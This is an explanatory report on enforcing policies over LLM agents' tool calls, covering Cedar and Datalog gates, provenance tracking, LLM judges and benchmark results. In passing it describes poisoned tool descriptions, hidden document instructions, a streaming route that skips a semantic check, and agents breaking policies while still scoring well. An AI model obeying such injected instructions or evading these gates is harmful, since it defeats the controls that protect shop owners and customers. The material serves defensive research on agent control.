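Zhu and Wang tested the gateway with three open-weight language models, which wrote the certificates and proposed the calls. Each model attempted each of 34 invented tasks three times. No unsafe action took effect in the 198 trials that involved an attack or an ambiguous request. But the gateway accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the request, which would have waited for human review. In 24 of these, the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to stop an inflated entry. In the other 16, a poisoned tool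 description had misled the agent.

The zero is only limited reassurance, because the system also completed none of the 108 legitimate trials without review. It produced a draft in 36 of them, and 67 failed because the model's call was malformed. Zhu and Wang did not run the same models with the fixed policy alone, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the certificates contributed.

Translation was the weakest step. In a separate test, the models identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of requests, but the right limits on resources in only 18% to 58%. Zhu and Wang then rescored the earlier trials with stricter checks on the certificates, which would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts but also 21 of the 36 useful ones. Zhu and Wang wrote these checks after seeing the failures, so the checks may do worse on new tasks.

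### What default-deny contributes

Default-deny makes the translation condition much easier to check, because the approver only has to compare each permit with the record, and the shop's policy has three permits. The gate refuses unforeseen actions by default, such as calls to a newly added export tool. A default-allow policy would meet the condition only if it forbade every action the reviewers didn't approve, including actions nobody had thought of.

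Default-deny has no effect on actions that the rules cover. If the R2 rule permitted refunds of 1,000 dollars, the gate would let them through. A permit may also cover more than its author intended, because it admits every request that meets its conditions. Suppose an update gives the email tool a bcc field for hidden copies. The R3 rule only excludes cc, so a message with a hidden copy to an outsider would still match the permit, and the default would not apply. The guarantee would no longer hold in this case anyway, because the tool has changed since the reviewers examined it.

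The guarantee also doesn't ensure that approved actions will go through, since a gate that refuses everything satisfies it. Shivakumar and colleagues treat blocking forbidden actions and allowing legitimate work as separate properties, and they show that one change can damage both. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the gate tries the permissions in that order. If someone widens the permission for B to cover either file, deleting A uses up the widened permission. The agent can then no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time with the remaining permission.

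### From approved to safe

The first five conditions establish that the review approved everything the agent did. Showing that the agent acted safely requires a sixth condition, judgement, which holds if the approved actions are acceptable in every circumstance and combination that the policy allows. Together, the six conditions imply that everything the agent did was acceptable.

Suppose a billing error charges 5,000 customers twice. Overnight, the agent pays each of them a justified refund of less than 100 dollars, and the next morning the shop can't pay its staff. The first five conditions all hold, and the reviewers approved every one of those refunds, but they never considered the effect of thousands falling due at once.

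Combinations of tool calls are hard to review because there are so many. An agent with three tools can make ten calls in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different sequences, even ignoring the calls' arguments. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) argues that per-action authorization does not compose, so a series of acceptable actions may be unacceptable as a whole. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most existing systems verify single actions and that none reliably ensures the safety of a whole task at scale.

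Judgement also concerns only what the agent does. An agent that never answers a complaint takes no unapproved action, yet it breaks R6.

### What a gate can enforce at all

The shop left R6 uncompiled because a gate can only permit or refuse. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves a general limit of this kind for monitors that observe a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to violate a policy. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it cannot use information about the program's future steps or about other runs the program might have made.

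A safety property requires that no "bad thing" happens during any execution. Any violation occurs after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can undo it. For example, "No refund exceeds 100 dollars" is a safety property, because a larger refund violates it as soon as the money goes out. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" happens. "Every complaint eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, because an answer may still come no matter how long the customer has waited.

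Schneider's argument derives three requirements from what the monitor can observe. Let P(σ) mean that an execution σ is acceptable.

- The monitor observes one execution at a time, so the policy must judge each by itself. A program complies exactly when P(σ) holds for every execution σ it can produce.
- The monitor cannot count on a later step to put things right, because the program might stop first. If a finite execution τ is unacceptable, every continuation of it must be unacceptable too: not P(τ) implies not P(τσ) for every σ.
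- The monitor must reject a bad execution at some definite point. If P(σ) is false, then P is already false for the first *i* steps of σ, for some finite *i*.

Any policy that meets all three requirements is a safety property. Restrictions on information flow do not meet the requirement that each execution be judged by itself, because finding out whether a secret influenced a message means comparing executions in which the secret differs. If the reviewers meant by R4 that another customer's data must not even influence an email, a monitor of this kind could not enforce exactly that, only something stricter, such as allowing only fixed templates.

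Monitors can't enforce every safety property, so the converse of Schneider's result is false. His example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Exceeding that limit is a definite bad event, so the rule is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. R6 is also a safety property because it has a one-day deadline, and the gate can't enforce it for the same reason.

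Schneider's monitor stops the whole program, while a gate refuses one call and lets the agent continue. He notes that letting a monitor notify the program instead of stopping it would not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the result to agents with tools. A gate that must block every violation but never interfere with a compliant run can enforce exactly those safety properties whose violations it can detect from the actions so far.

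Ray illustrates the limit with the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate has to allow or block the payment before the confirmation exists. If it allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, it cannot take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it also blocks runs in which the confirmation would have followed.

His theorem also assumes that the facts behind each decision are correct. This assumption is reasonable for an amount of money, but less so for whether an email contains personal data, which only a fallible classifier can estimate.

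A monitor that can hold an action and release it later can enforce more policies. It could hold the payment until the agent also proposes the confirmation. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system for agents that holds effects this way. Such a system needs somewhere to store the held effects, and it must tell the agent when it refuses one, or the agent will carry on as if the action had taken place.

Schneider's assumptions resemble the conditions above. The monitor must be able to stop the program, the program must not be able to corrupt the monitor, and the monitor's input must be correct and complete. His example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. To apply it, the policy's author must identify every way to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target."

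R2's limit on the total refund per order is a safety property, and a monitor that keeps a running total could enforce it. Schneider's theorem doesn't rule this out, but the shop's rule can't do it because plain Cedar keeps no record of earlier refunds.

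## What a policy language can and cannot express

The shop's Cedar rules enforce R1, R3 and part of R2. A more expressive policy language could cover more of the review record, but how much more depends on what information the gate needs to check whether an action complies.

| What the gate must know | Statement | Question the gate must answer |
|---|---|---|
| The current call | R1, R3 | Do the customer numbers match? Is the recipient the address on file? |
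| Earlier calls | R2 | How much has the agent already refunded on this order? Did a supervisor approve more? |
| Where data came from | R4 | Did another customer's data influence this email? |
| The meaning of a text | R5 | Does the complaint justify a refund? |
| A duty to act | R6 | Which complaints still have no answer? |

The facts needed for R1 and R3 arrive with the request, so plain Cedar can check both. To check R2 and R4, the shop also needs a record of what the agent has done and read. R5 depends on interpreting a complaint. R6 requires an action, so refusing calls can't enforce it.

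Languages also differ in how they handle statements about the current call. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) describe a policy engine that stores which kinds of data belong to which wider class. A rule against reading health information also covers genetic test results once someone has listed them as health information. Without this feature, they argue, a new type of record stays unprotected until a person updates the rule. That is true when the policy is a list of prohibitions, but under default-deny a forgotten update causes a false denial instead.

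### Earlier calls

Suppose the agent refunds 60 dollars on order A-77 for a broken lamp, then refunds another 60 dollars on the same order an hour later. Rule R2 compares each call with the limit of 10,000 cents. Each call is for 6,000 cents, so both pass, and the customer receives 120 dollars.

To catch the second refund, the gate has to add the new amount to the earlier ones. The rule below does this in Datalog, a logic language in which the statement to the left of ":-" holds if every condition to the right holds. It adapts a rule from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) that stops a coding agent from making further edits once more than 1,000 changed lines are waiting for a security scan.

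```
Deny(a) :-
  Actions(a),
  is_tool(a, "issue_refund"),
  order = tool_arg(a, "order_id"),
  earlier = sum cents : { Refund(_, order, cents) },
  earlier + tool_arg(a, "amount_cents") > 10000.
```

On the first call, the earlier total is zero and the new total is 6,000, so the rule does not apply. On the second call, 6,000 plus 6,000 is 12,000, so the gate denies the refund. A second refund of 40 dollars would still pass. The rule only denies, so the policy also needs a permit for refunds.

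The gate must store an identifier, the order number and the amount for every refund. The underscore in the rule stands for the identifier. Refunds need identifiers because Datalog keeps facts as a set, so identical facts count once. Without them, two 40-dollar refunds on the same order would add up to 40 dollars, and the agent could keep issuing 40-dollar refunds indefinitely.

R2 has no time limit, so the shop has to keep these records for as long as it accepts refunds on the order, and share them among all sessions and copies of the agent. Dogwood's short history would catch a second refund later in the same session but not one the following week. The gate also has to record a refund at the moment it permits the call. Otherwise two copies of the agent could each request 60 dollars at the same time, and the gate would check both requests against an earlier total of zero.

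A policy must also settle whether a failed call counts against a permission. If the refund system times out, the shop may not know whether the money went out. Counting the attempt may block a legitimate retry, and ignoring it may let the agent pay twice. In Agenra, the policy language of Shivakumar and colleagues, the monitor counts the attempt against the permission before the tool runs and does not reverse this if the tool fails.

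Rules other than totals can also depend on history. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, gives the example of an organisation that lets a person draft payments and approve payments, but not both in the same workflow. Each step passes when the gate checks it alone, so the policy needs a separate constraint on the sequence.

### Agenra and its proofs

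Each permission in Agenra has a counter and a quota, which is one use unless the author sets another number. The user and the application have separate lists of permissions with separate counters, and a call must fit both lists. An email to two recipients uses two units of quota, even if both addresses are the same.

These quotas count uses within a single task, not money. Agenra can also restrict an argument to a numeric range, so the shop could permit one refund of at most 100 dollars per task. That would stop the second 60-dollar refund only if it came in the same task, because the count restarts with each task. It would also refuse a 20-dollar refund after a 30-dollar one in the same task, which R2 allows.

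R2's exception for supervisors also depends on an earlier event, and exactly what the gate stores about that event matters. Agenra ties each approval to one exact call and allows it to be used only once, so an agent that edits an approved message needs a new approval. The airline policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for their own system is looser because it accepts a customer's confirmation from anywhere in the conversation that led to the action, without linking it to a particular reservation. Under a rule like that, a supervisor's approval of a 120-dollar refund on one order could cover a refund on another.

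Shivakumar and colleagues used Lean to prove several properties of the core program that decides each call:

- An author can require an argument to come from a particular operation, for example that an email's body must come from a tool that removes private fields. The core's check succeeds exactly when the recorded history shows that origin.
- Raising a quota, adding permissions at the end of a list, or swapping permissions that never match the same action can't break a sequence of calls that worked before, provided the tools return the same results.
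- No email to an outsider can derive from a confidential source unless the data passed through an operation that the application trusts to release it. This assumes complete tracking and correct labels. For the running program, the proof covers a restricted case, in which ordinary operations leave a value's sensitivity unchanged.

The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates the policy and passes calls to the core, or what the tools do. They also assume the agent makes one call at a time, so they don't cover two refunds in progress at once. In a test on 51 policy changes that the researchers wrote themselves, the checks certified all 21 that kept existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one.

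### Where data came from

An email's recipient and body don't show what the agent read before writing it. FORGE, a system by Palumbo and colleagues that first circulated in 2026 as PCAS, records this information in a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, with an arrow to every later event that may depend on it. A model's output gets an arrow from every message in its input, because the system can't determine which of them the model used.

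Their running example is a policy against sending an external message that untrusted input has influenced and that carries sensitive data. In Datalog, the policy is a single line:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

Other rules spread the labels through the graph. In simplified form, those for untrusted input are:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
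```

The second of these lines refers to itself, so a label can travel along any number of arrows. This is how the gate decides on one email:

1. The agent reads a document from a vendor, which enters the graph as event v3 with the label "untrusted".
2. It reads an internal file, and the result enters as v5 with the label "sensitive".
3. It proposes an email to an outside address, v6. FORGE holds the call until the graph contains everything v6 depends on.
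4. The rules carry the untrusted label from v3 to v6 and the sensitive label from v5 to v6.
5. All three conditions for a denial hold, so FORGE blocks the email and tells the agent why.

For R4, a similar rule could deny any email that depends on another customer's record. It would also deny an email that repeats nothing from that record, because the graph shows only that the agent had read it. Extra arrows in the graph cause false denials, and a missing arrow can let a leak through. Palumbo and colleagues therefore make their guarantee depend on intercepting every relevant action and recording events accurately. These requirements correspond to the coverage and accurate-facts conditions.

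The October 2026 version of their paper reports these results:

| Test | Size | Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified files | 5 trials per configuration | Successful leaks | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 in each of three configurations |
| Drug-label database | 15 trials each way | Unauthorized requests that ran | 40 | 0 |
| AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark | 5 rounds of 949 attacked runs | Successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
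| Airline customer service | 600 trials each way | Completed tasks | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer service | 1,368 trials each way | Completed tasks | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The zeros for the classified files and the drug-label database come from small tests. They are largely expected, because a denied call can't run, but they do show that the interception worked in those set-ups. In the drug-label test, the agents gave the right answer in all 15 trials, with or without FORGE.

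The two customer-service tests come from τ²-Bench, a public benchmark, and used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. FORGE denied 93 calls in 68 of the airline trials and 153 calls in 131 of the retail trials. The agents still completed the task in 52 of those airline trials and 108 of those retail trials, often after reading the reason for the denial and trying something else. The gain was uneven, and Gemini's airline score fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

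The benchmark mainly scores the final result, so an agent can complete a task while breaking the policy. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, agents looked up products before the customer had signed in, and 13 of those trials still got full marks. Both written policies also limit the agent to one tool call at a time, but the Datalog versions omit this requirement. Airline agents broke it in 34.5% of their tool-using turns without FORGE and 34.0% with it, so the gate made practically no difference.

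The published customer-service rules are all prohibitions, and FORGE has a separate setting for actions that no rule covers. These scores therefore measure the effect of the prohibitions, not of default-deny.

In the AgentDojo test, with GPT-4o as the agent, more precise tracking let the agent complete more of its legitimate tasks. One policy refused any consequential call once untrusted content had entered the agent's context. It cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of its legitimate tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 83.7% without FORGE. The policy in the table checks individual arguments, such as whether an email address came from the user's own request, and let the agent complete 62.5% of those tasks.

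### Confidentiality across runs

Tracking is a substitute for a stricter requirement that a gate can't check. Suppose the agent normally tells customer C-1041 that a refund takes three days, but says five days whenever customer C-2093 is under investigation for fraud. The email contains only "five days" and looks harmless, but its wording depends on C-2093's data. Comparing it with the email from a run in which C-2093 is not under investigation would reveal this.

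The strict form of R4 is a version of noninterference, a requirement from computer security. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (2022) defines a simple variant that compares every pair of runs. In the shop's case, let I(σ) be everything that goes into a run σ except other customers' data, and let O(σ) be what the signed-in customer receives. The requirement is then:

for all runs σ and σ′, if I(σ) = I(σ′), then O(σ) = O(σ′).

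A gate observes only the current run, and no single run can violate noninterference. *Hypercontracts* (2021) explains that refuting noninterference takes two runs that start from the same public state and end in different public states. Clarkson and Schneider coined the term "hyperproperty" in 2008 for requirements that relate several runs, according to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025). An ordinary property can be written as a set of acceptable runs, while *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of runs. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all its possible runs is one of those sets.

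Tracking checks whether the agent had read the other customer's record, rather than whether the email would have been different. If the agent had read it, the gate refuses the email even when the wording would have been the same. If it hadn't, and the graph is complete, the record can't have influenced the wording directly. Information can still escape through what the agent doesn't do. If the agent sends no email when C-2093 is under investigation, C-1041 may learn something from the silence, and there is no tool call for the gate to refuse. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, also warn that implicit flows make strict enforcement difficult.

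Testers could look for such leaks before deployment by running two copies of the agent that differ only in the other customer's data and comparing the emails. But a difference wouldn't prove a leak, because a language model may word two emails differently by chance.

It is easier to keep the data away from the agent in the first place. R1 already prevents most of the disclosures that R4 is meant to stop, because an agent that reads only the signed-in customer's orders has little else to disclose. The main remaining danger is memory shared between sessions. Palumbo and colleagues describe this problem in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that serves several people through different messaging channels. Health details from a private conversation could surface when a manager asked about scheduling. To address this, Palumbo and colleagues split the assistant into four agents with separate memories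 and put FORGE between them.

### How much of a policy ordinary code can enforce

Hong and colleagues measured how many written requirements a program can enforce without relying on a model's judgement. They call this symbolic enforcement. They went through the policies for three test agents sentence by sentence, discarded sentences that only gave information or concerned the wider system, and classified the rest.

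| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service (τ²-Bench) | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| In-car voice assistant (CAR-bench) | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records assistant (MedAgentBench) | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Most of the enforceable requirements needed only simple checks, such as comparing a call's arguments with a database. Five of the 93, all for the medical assistant, needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of information. On this evidence, a language like plain Cedar may handle much of a typical policy as long as the tools supply the right facts. Systems like FORGE would matter for the small remainder, which may still include the requirements with the most at stake.

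The 74% figure may not hold for a design review. The texts are benchmark policies, and language models wrote the medical one. Excluding the medical policy raises the share to 86%. Hong and colleagues also selected benchmarks whose requirements were clear enough to verify, and only 7 of the 80 security and safety benchmarks they surveyed met that standard. A much smaller share of a review record full of words like "appropriate" would be enforceable. The researchers judged enforceability themselves, although they also implemented most of the checks. Some of those checks, such as ones that enforce fixed templates for the agent's replies, do not apply to tool calls.

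The checks often needed facts that the tools did not supply, so the researchers added arguments to 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical tools. The tool for cancelling a ticket, for example, was given a user number argument to compare with the ticket's owner. The model fills in that number, so the check catches accidental errors but not an agent following a hidden instruction to supply the owner's number. The shop's R1 rule avoids this weakness by taking the customer's number from the sign-in token.

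With the rules only in its prompt, GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% of 50 airline tasks, 21% of 100 car tasks and 23% of 300 medical tasks. The checks reduced this to zero by design. The completion rate rose in all three tests, though the airline increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

The requirements that code could not enforce fell into four categories: tone and style, not inventing information, following a conversational procedure, and common sense. Hong and colleagues' example of a common-sense requirement is a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. They suggest a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation".

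Palumbo and colleagues nevertheless include this requirement in their Datalog policy for the same airline. Their rule denies a compensation certificate unless the condition UserRequestedCompensation is true. The rule is exact, but something still has to interpret the customer's words to decide whether that condition is true.

### A language model as judge

A second language model can interpret requirements like R5. Google Cloud offers this as "semantic governance policies", which administrators write in plain English and the engine does not translate into a policy language. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, a language model compares the call with the rules, the user's request, the chat history and the descriptions of the available tools. By default, the call must both comply with the rules and match what the user asked for. If the call fails either test, the engine replaces it with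 a denial and an explanation.

The Help Net Security article *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes Google's example of a finance agent that may send unreleased results only to addresses inside the company. The agent can email them to the controller but not to an outside investor. When a document contains a hidden instruction to delete draft forecasts, the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. A Cedar rule could check the email addresses but could not compare an action with the meaning of the user's request.

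The judge can make mistakes, and Google Cloud's documentation gives no error rates. "Because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary," Google software engineer Deepti Sehrawat wrote, according to Help Net Security. She recommends a trial run before enforcement and advises customers to keep their other controls. She also warns that the engine does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model delivers piece by piece. An agent that uses streaming can avoid the check entirely.

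This kind of gate also has a different default from Cedar's. As Google describes it, a call passes if it breaks no rule and matches the user's request, so no rule has to permit it. If an update gave the shop's agent a tool for exporting the customer list and a user asked for an export, the judge could let the call through unless a rule forbade it. Google tells customers to keep their ordinary access permissions, which could still block the export.

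One of Google's example rules prohibits automatic refunds above 75 dollars, which stops the agent from refunding an 89-dollar order. A Cedar rule makes that comparison exactly, so using a judge instead adds a chance of error for no benefit. A judge is even less suited to the 60-dollar case. It might detect two refunds in one chat, but it would have to add up the amounts from the text, without a stored total for the order.

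R5 is a better use for a judge, but the evidence limits what any judge can do. The customer writes the complaint, so unless the judge also sees other evidence, such as a photograph or a delivery record, a convincing false story may pass as easily as a true one. The complaint may also contain instructions aimed at the judge.

A policy can combine exact rules with a model's judgement. In the OpenClaw case, FORGE uses a language model to check whether a reply to the manager gives reasons for someone's absence. The model rejected a draft that mentioned doctor's appointments and passed a second draft that gave only the times when the person was unavailable or free. Palumbo and colleagues caution that a cleverly worded reply could get past this check, and they haven't measured how often that happens under attack. If the shop used such a model only to refuse calls that its exact rules already permit,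 a wrong approval could not let the agent make a call that those rules forbid.

### Duties to act

Duties like the one in R6 need a different kind of rule. Joshi and colleagues write these duties in a deontic policy language, which covers obligations as well as permissions and prohibitions. It can also express a dispensation, which releases the agent from an obligation. Their prototype, AgenticRei, checks each action outside the model and denies anything that no rule permits.

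In one example, an agent may install software on a company computer but must then notify the head of information security. When the agent proposes the installation, AgenticRei permits it and records the duty before returning the result with a reminder attached. It also sets a deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it.

When AgenticRei permits the installation, it always creates the duty to send the notification, whatever the model does, but it can't make the agent send it. Joshi and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, and rely on deadlines and later audits for getting the notification sent. They propose that the recipient issue a signed receipt so that software can confirm the agent has done its duty, but they are still working on this.

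In one payments example, an agent may not make a high-value payment without treasury approval. If it has approval, it may pay but must file a report with a US financial authority within 15 days. A dispensation removes the reporting duty for certain exempt customers, and a separate priority rule lets the approved payment override the general prohibition. Joshi and colleagues argue that engines like Cedar can't express this kind of override. Cedar can reach the same decision with an "unless" clause in the prohibition, but it has no separate priority rule that an auditor could inspect. The reporting duty and the dispensation add more to what Cedar offers than the priority rule does.

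The prototype makes each decision in under 10 milliseconds, but it only simulates the credential check, and the paper reports no trial with a working agent. R6 poses a further difficulty because a duty in these examples begins when the gate permits an action, whereas the duty to answer begins when a complaint arrives. The shop could attach the duty to the agent's first order lookup for the complaint, but then a complaint the agent never opens would create no duty. An alert on the complaints inbox itself would cover both opened and unopened complaints.

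A gate can sometimes enforce a duty indirectly by withholding something the agent needs. Palumbo and colleagues use FORGE to block a coding agent from publishing code until it has run a successful security scan since its last edit. In their demonstration, the agent ran the scan, found a flaw in its own code, fixed it and then published. This works because publishing is part of the task. The shop could similarly block new refunds while an old complaint is overdue, but that would make other customers wait, and it would have no effect on an agent that had stopped working altogether.

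## Checking the policy against the review

The shop's drafter has written three permits and a list of requirements that the policy doesn't enforce. Before the rules go live, someone has to check that the policy permits nothing the review did not approve (the translation condition). Software can do part of this. The table shows three questions to ask about a rule, each with a faulty version of the R2 rule.

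| Question | Faulty version of the R2 rule | How to find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well formed? | The rule reads "amount", but the tool has only "amount_cents". | Compare the rule with the tool's schema. |
| Does it behave sensibly? | The amount must be above 10,000 cents and at most 100 cents, so no refund ever passes. | Analyse the logic, run tests or replay past calls. |
| Does it mean what the review meant? | The limit is 100,000 cents, so the agent can refund 1,000 dollars. | Ask someone who knows what R2 means. |

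Cedar's schema check detects the wrong name, and its logic analysis detects the impossible condition. Neither detects the extra zero, because a $1,000 limit could be right for another shop.

### Prose and structured records

Let A be the set of requests the reviewers approved and P the set the policy permits. The translation condition is P ⊆ A. A request in P but not in A is an unapproved action that the gate allows, and a request in A but not in P is a false denial. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, treats these errors differently. Blocking some permitted operations keeps the restrictions intact but prevents some useful work, while allowing anything beyond the policy requires new authorization. In the survey's email example, the user's policy is correct, but its translation drops the limits on recipients and content.

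A program can check whether a request belongs to P, but it can't do this for A while A exists only as English sentences. A sentence such as "at most 100 dollars per order in total" would first have to be turned into a formula. A language model can write the formula quickly, but somebody would still have to check it against the sentence. Surapani and colleagues list several ways to turn natural language into authorization rules and find that none yet has formal guarantees. They also warn against letting the governed model write its own policy, because a manipulated prompt could then give the agent more authority.

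Whether a policy behaves sensibly is easier to check mechanically, but only after someone has defined what counts as sensible. For example, a team might require that no rule permits everything, or that the agent can always reach the tools it needs to sign customers in.

A structured record moves part of the third question within reach of software. Suppose the reviewers had filled in a form for R2:

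```
statement:    R2
tool:         issue_refund
limit:        10000 (amount_cents)
counted over: all refunds on the same order
exception:    approval by a supervisor
```

A program can now compare the limit in the form with the limit in the policy and report the extra zero. It can also report that plain Cedar can't enforce a total over several refunds. Someone must still check the form, but the reviewers can do that without reading Cedar, while they remember why they chose 100 dollars. Surapani and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which people approve templates for common tasks in advance, which are easier to verify but less flexible. A word like "justified" in R5 would remain prose in any form, so a program couldn't compare it with the policy.

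### How NOMOS compiles a policy

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured what goes wrong when a language model compiles prose into rules. Its compiler, from the company Corners, compiles the airline and retail policies of the τ²-bench benchmark. These policies are instructions for customer-service agents, so the results apply to a design review only by analogy. The compiled rules can only block calls, and a call that no rule mentions goes through, so NOMOS is not a default-deny system.

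The compiler works in four passes:

1. *Parse* splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. *Extract* gives the clauses to a language model, which proposes candidate rules. The compiler repeats this five times because the model's answers vary.
3. *Resolve* checks each candidate, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It also merges duplicates and drops candidates that lack a majority across the five runs.
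4. *Materialize* writes out the surviving rules with their source clauses, plus a report of every repair and rejection.

Only the second pass uses a language model, and the model can't invent conditions. It chooses from a fixed vocabulary of 34 conditions, such as "the reservation is in basic economy", that people have prepared and programmed for three benchmark domains. One table lists the tools that can change whether a condition holds, such as a login tool for "the user is not authenticated". Another lists the arguments each condition reads. With these tables, the third pass only has to compare names, so it takes milliseconds and needs neither a theorem prover nor a second model. However, people have to do some of the translation by hand before the compiler starts.

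### Defects in the candidate rules

The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that find a customer, one by email and the other by name and zip code. The agent can't authenticate anyone without them, so it could never have used any tool. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

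Other candidates relied on arguments that their tools don't accept. Five airline candidates did this by applying a condition about insurance to the tool for changing flights. Some candidates required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status. Others required authentication in the airline domain, which has no authentication tool, or applied to every tool with no way to limit their scope.

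Yu and colleagues call these structural defects. They found them in 29 of 79 airline candidates (36.7%) and 7 of 53 retail candidates (13.2%). The compiler could repair five in each domain and rejected the rest.

| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five extractions | 79 | 53 |
| Rejected for a structural defect | 24 | 2 |
| Dropped for lack of a majority | 3 | 1 |
| Merged with an identical candidate | 42 | 45 |
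| Rules in the final policy | 10 | 5 |

Most of the reduction from 79 airline rules to 10 comes from merging duplicates, which are expected when the same text is extracted five times. Other rules among the 79 are also sound.

Yu and colleagues froze a separate pool of candidates and compiled it with and without the checks. Without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. With all the checks, every rule could. Their definition of a rule that can't work covers the same faults that the checks look for, so the result with all the checks is close to guaranteed. The unchecked result is more informative because it shows how common these faults are without the checks.

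A more capable model, a leading commercial one, made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 candidate airline rules read an argument that their tool didn't have. Another of its rules required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could be called, and would have blocked every call.

The deadlock check examines one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass it and still block each other if each guards the tool that would satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues built such a pair, and it loaded without an error or warning.

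Structural checks also can't detect a rule that runs but misstates the policy. The airline policy forbids modifying basic economy flights but allows customers to upgrade the cabin if they keep the same flights. The compiled rule blocks the tool that handles both kinds of change, so it refuses permitted upgrades. Yu and colleagues confirmed at least four such false denials in a sample of refusals. Their hand-written reference rules contain the same mistake, so comparing the compiled rules with the reference did not reveal it.

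A default-deny policy can have these defects too. If the permit for a login tool requires the customer to be logged in already, nobody can log in. This error is disruptive, but customers notice it on the first day. In a policy made of prohibitions, a rule that reads a missing argument may instead never take effect, as happened in the version of NOMOS for the AgentDojo benchmark.

### Replaying recorded conversations

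NOMOS also checks for rules that are structurally sound but behave badly. Before deployment, it applies the compiled rules to recorded conversations in which the agent had no gate. For each rule and tool, it counts the calls the rule would have refused in conversations that the benchmark scored as successful. If a rule would have refused nearly all of a tool's calls in those conversations, it is probably blocking legitimate work.

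The only error clearly caught was in a telecom policy that Yu and colleagues used during development. A clause requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiled rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check, but in the replay it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests (95.9%) in successful conversations. The same condition also restricted the tool for resuming a phone line, where it blocked none of the 44 calls to that tool. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend removing the faulty combination of rule and tool and keeping the rest of the rule.

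The check caught one problem, which isn't enough to show how often it works. Yu and colleagues also chose the warning threshold, 90% of calls refused, with this case in mind. No combination reached it in the airline or retail domains. The closest was the rule requiring confirmation before a booking, which refused five of six calls, largely because the agent had made several changes after a single "yes". The airline rule for sending certificates was not tested, because no successful conversation included such a call.

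Replay finds rules that refuse too much, so it doesn't test the translation condition, which is about rules that permit too much. An R2 rule with a limit of 1,000 dollars, for example, would pass the replay easily because it would refuse fewer refunds than the correct rule. A newly reviewed agent also has no past conversations to replay. The shop could collect some in log-only mode, though a test environment would be safer.

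### Results on τ²-bench

Yu and colleagues ran the compiled rules with an open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, as the agent. To count violations, they used separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer. They counted a call only if it changed data and, in runs with the gate, the gate let it through.

| Measure | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
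|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that change data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violating calls | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Trials completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Trials completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

With the gate, which refused 226 attempts, the airline agent made only a third as many changes. A gate could lower the violation rate just by blocking most changes, so the number of compliant changes matters too. Subtracting the violations leaves 119 compliant airline changes without the gate and 113 with it. For the retailer, compliant changes rose from 423 to 542. On these figures, the gate mostly removed violations and left legitimate work in place.

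The airline comparison depends on how one reads the policy. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, and the counts above assume that each change needs its own "yes". If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the violation rate without the gate falls to 36.8%. That leaves about 223 compliant changes without the gate, while the count with it stays at 113, so the gate roughly halved the number of compliant changes.

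The agent still completed more airline tasks with the gate. Yu and colleagues explain that a forbidden change corrupts the database that the benchmark scores, so the task can still succeed if the gate refuses the change. The gain of 8.4 percentage points on a single attempt could be due to chance, but the agent was significantly more likely to succeed on two, three or four attempts in a row. The small fall in completed retail tasks could also be due to chance. With Llama 3.3 70B as the airline agent, violations fell from 359 of 413 changes to 2 of 28, and completed trials rose from 22.8% to 46.8%.

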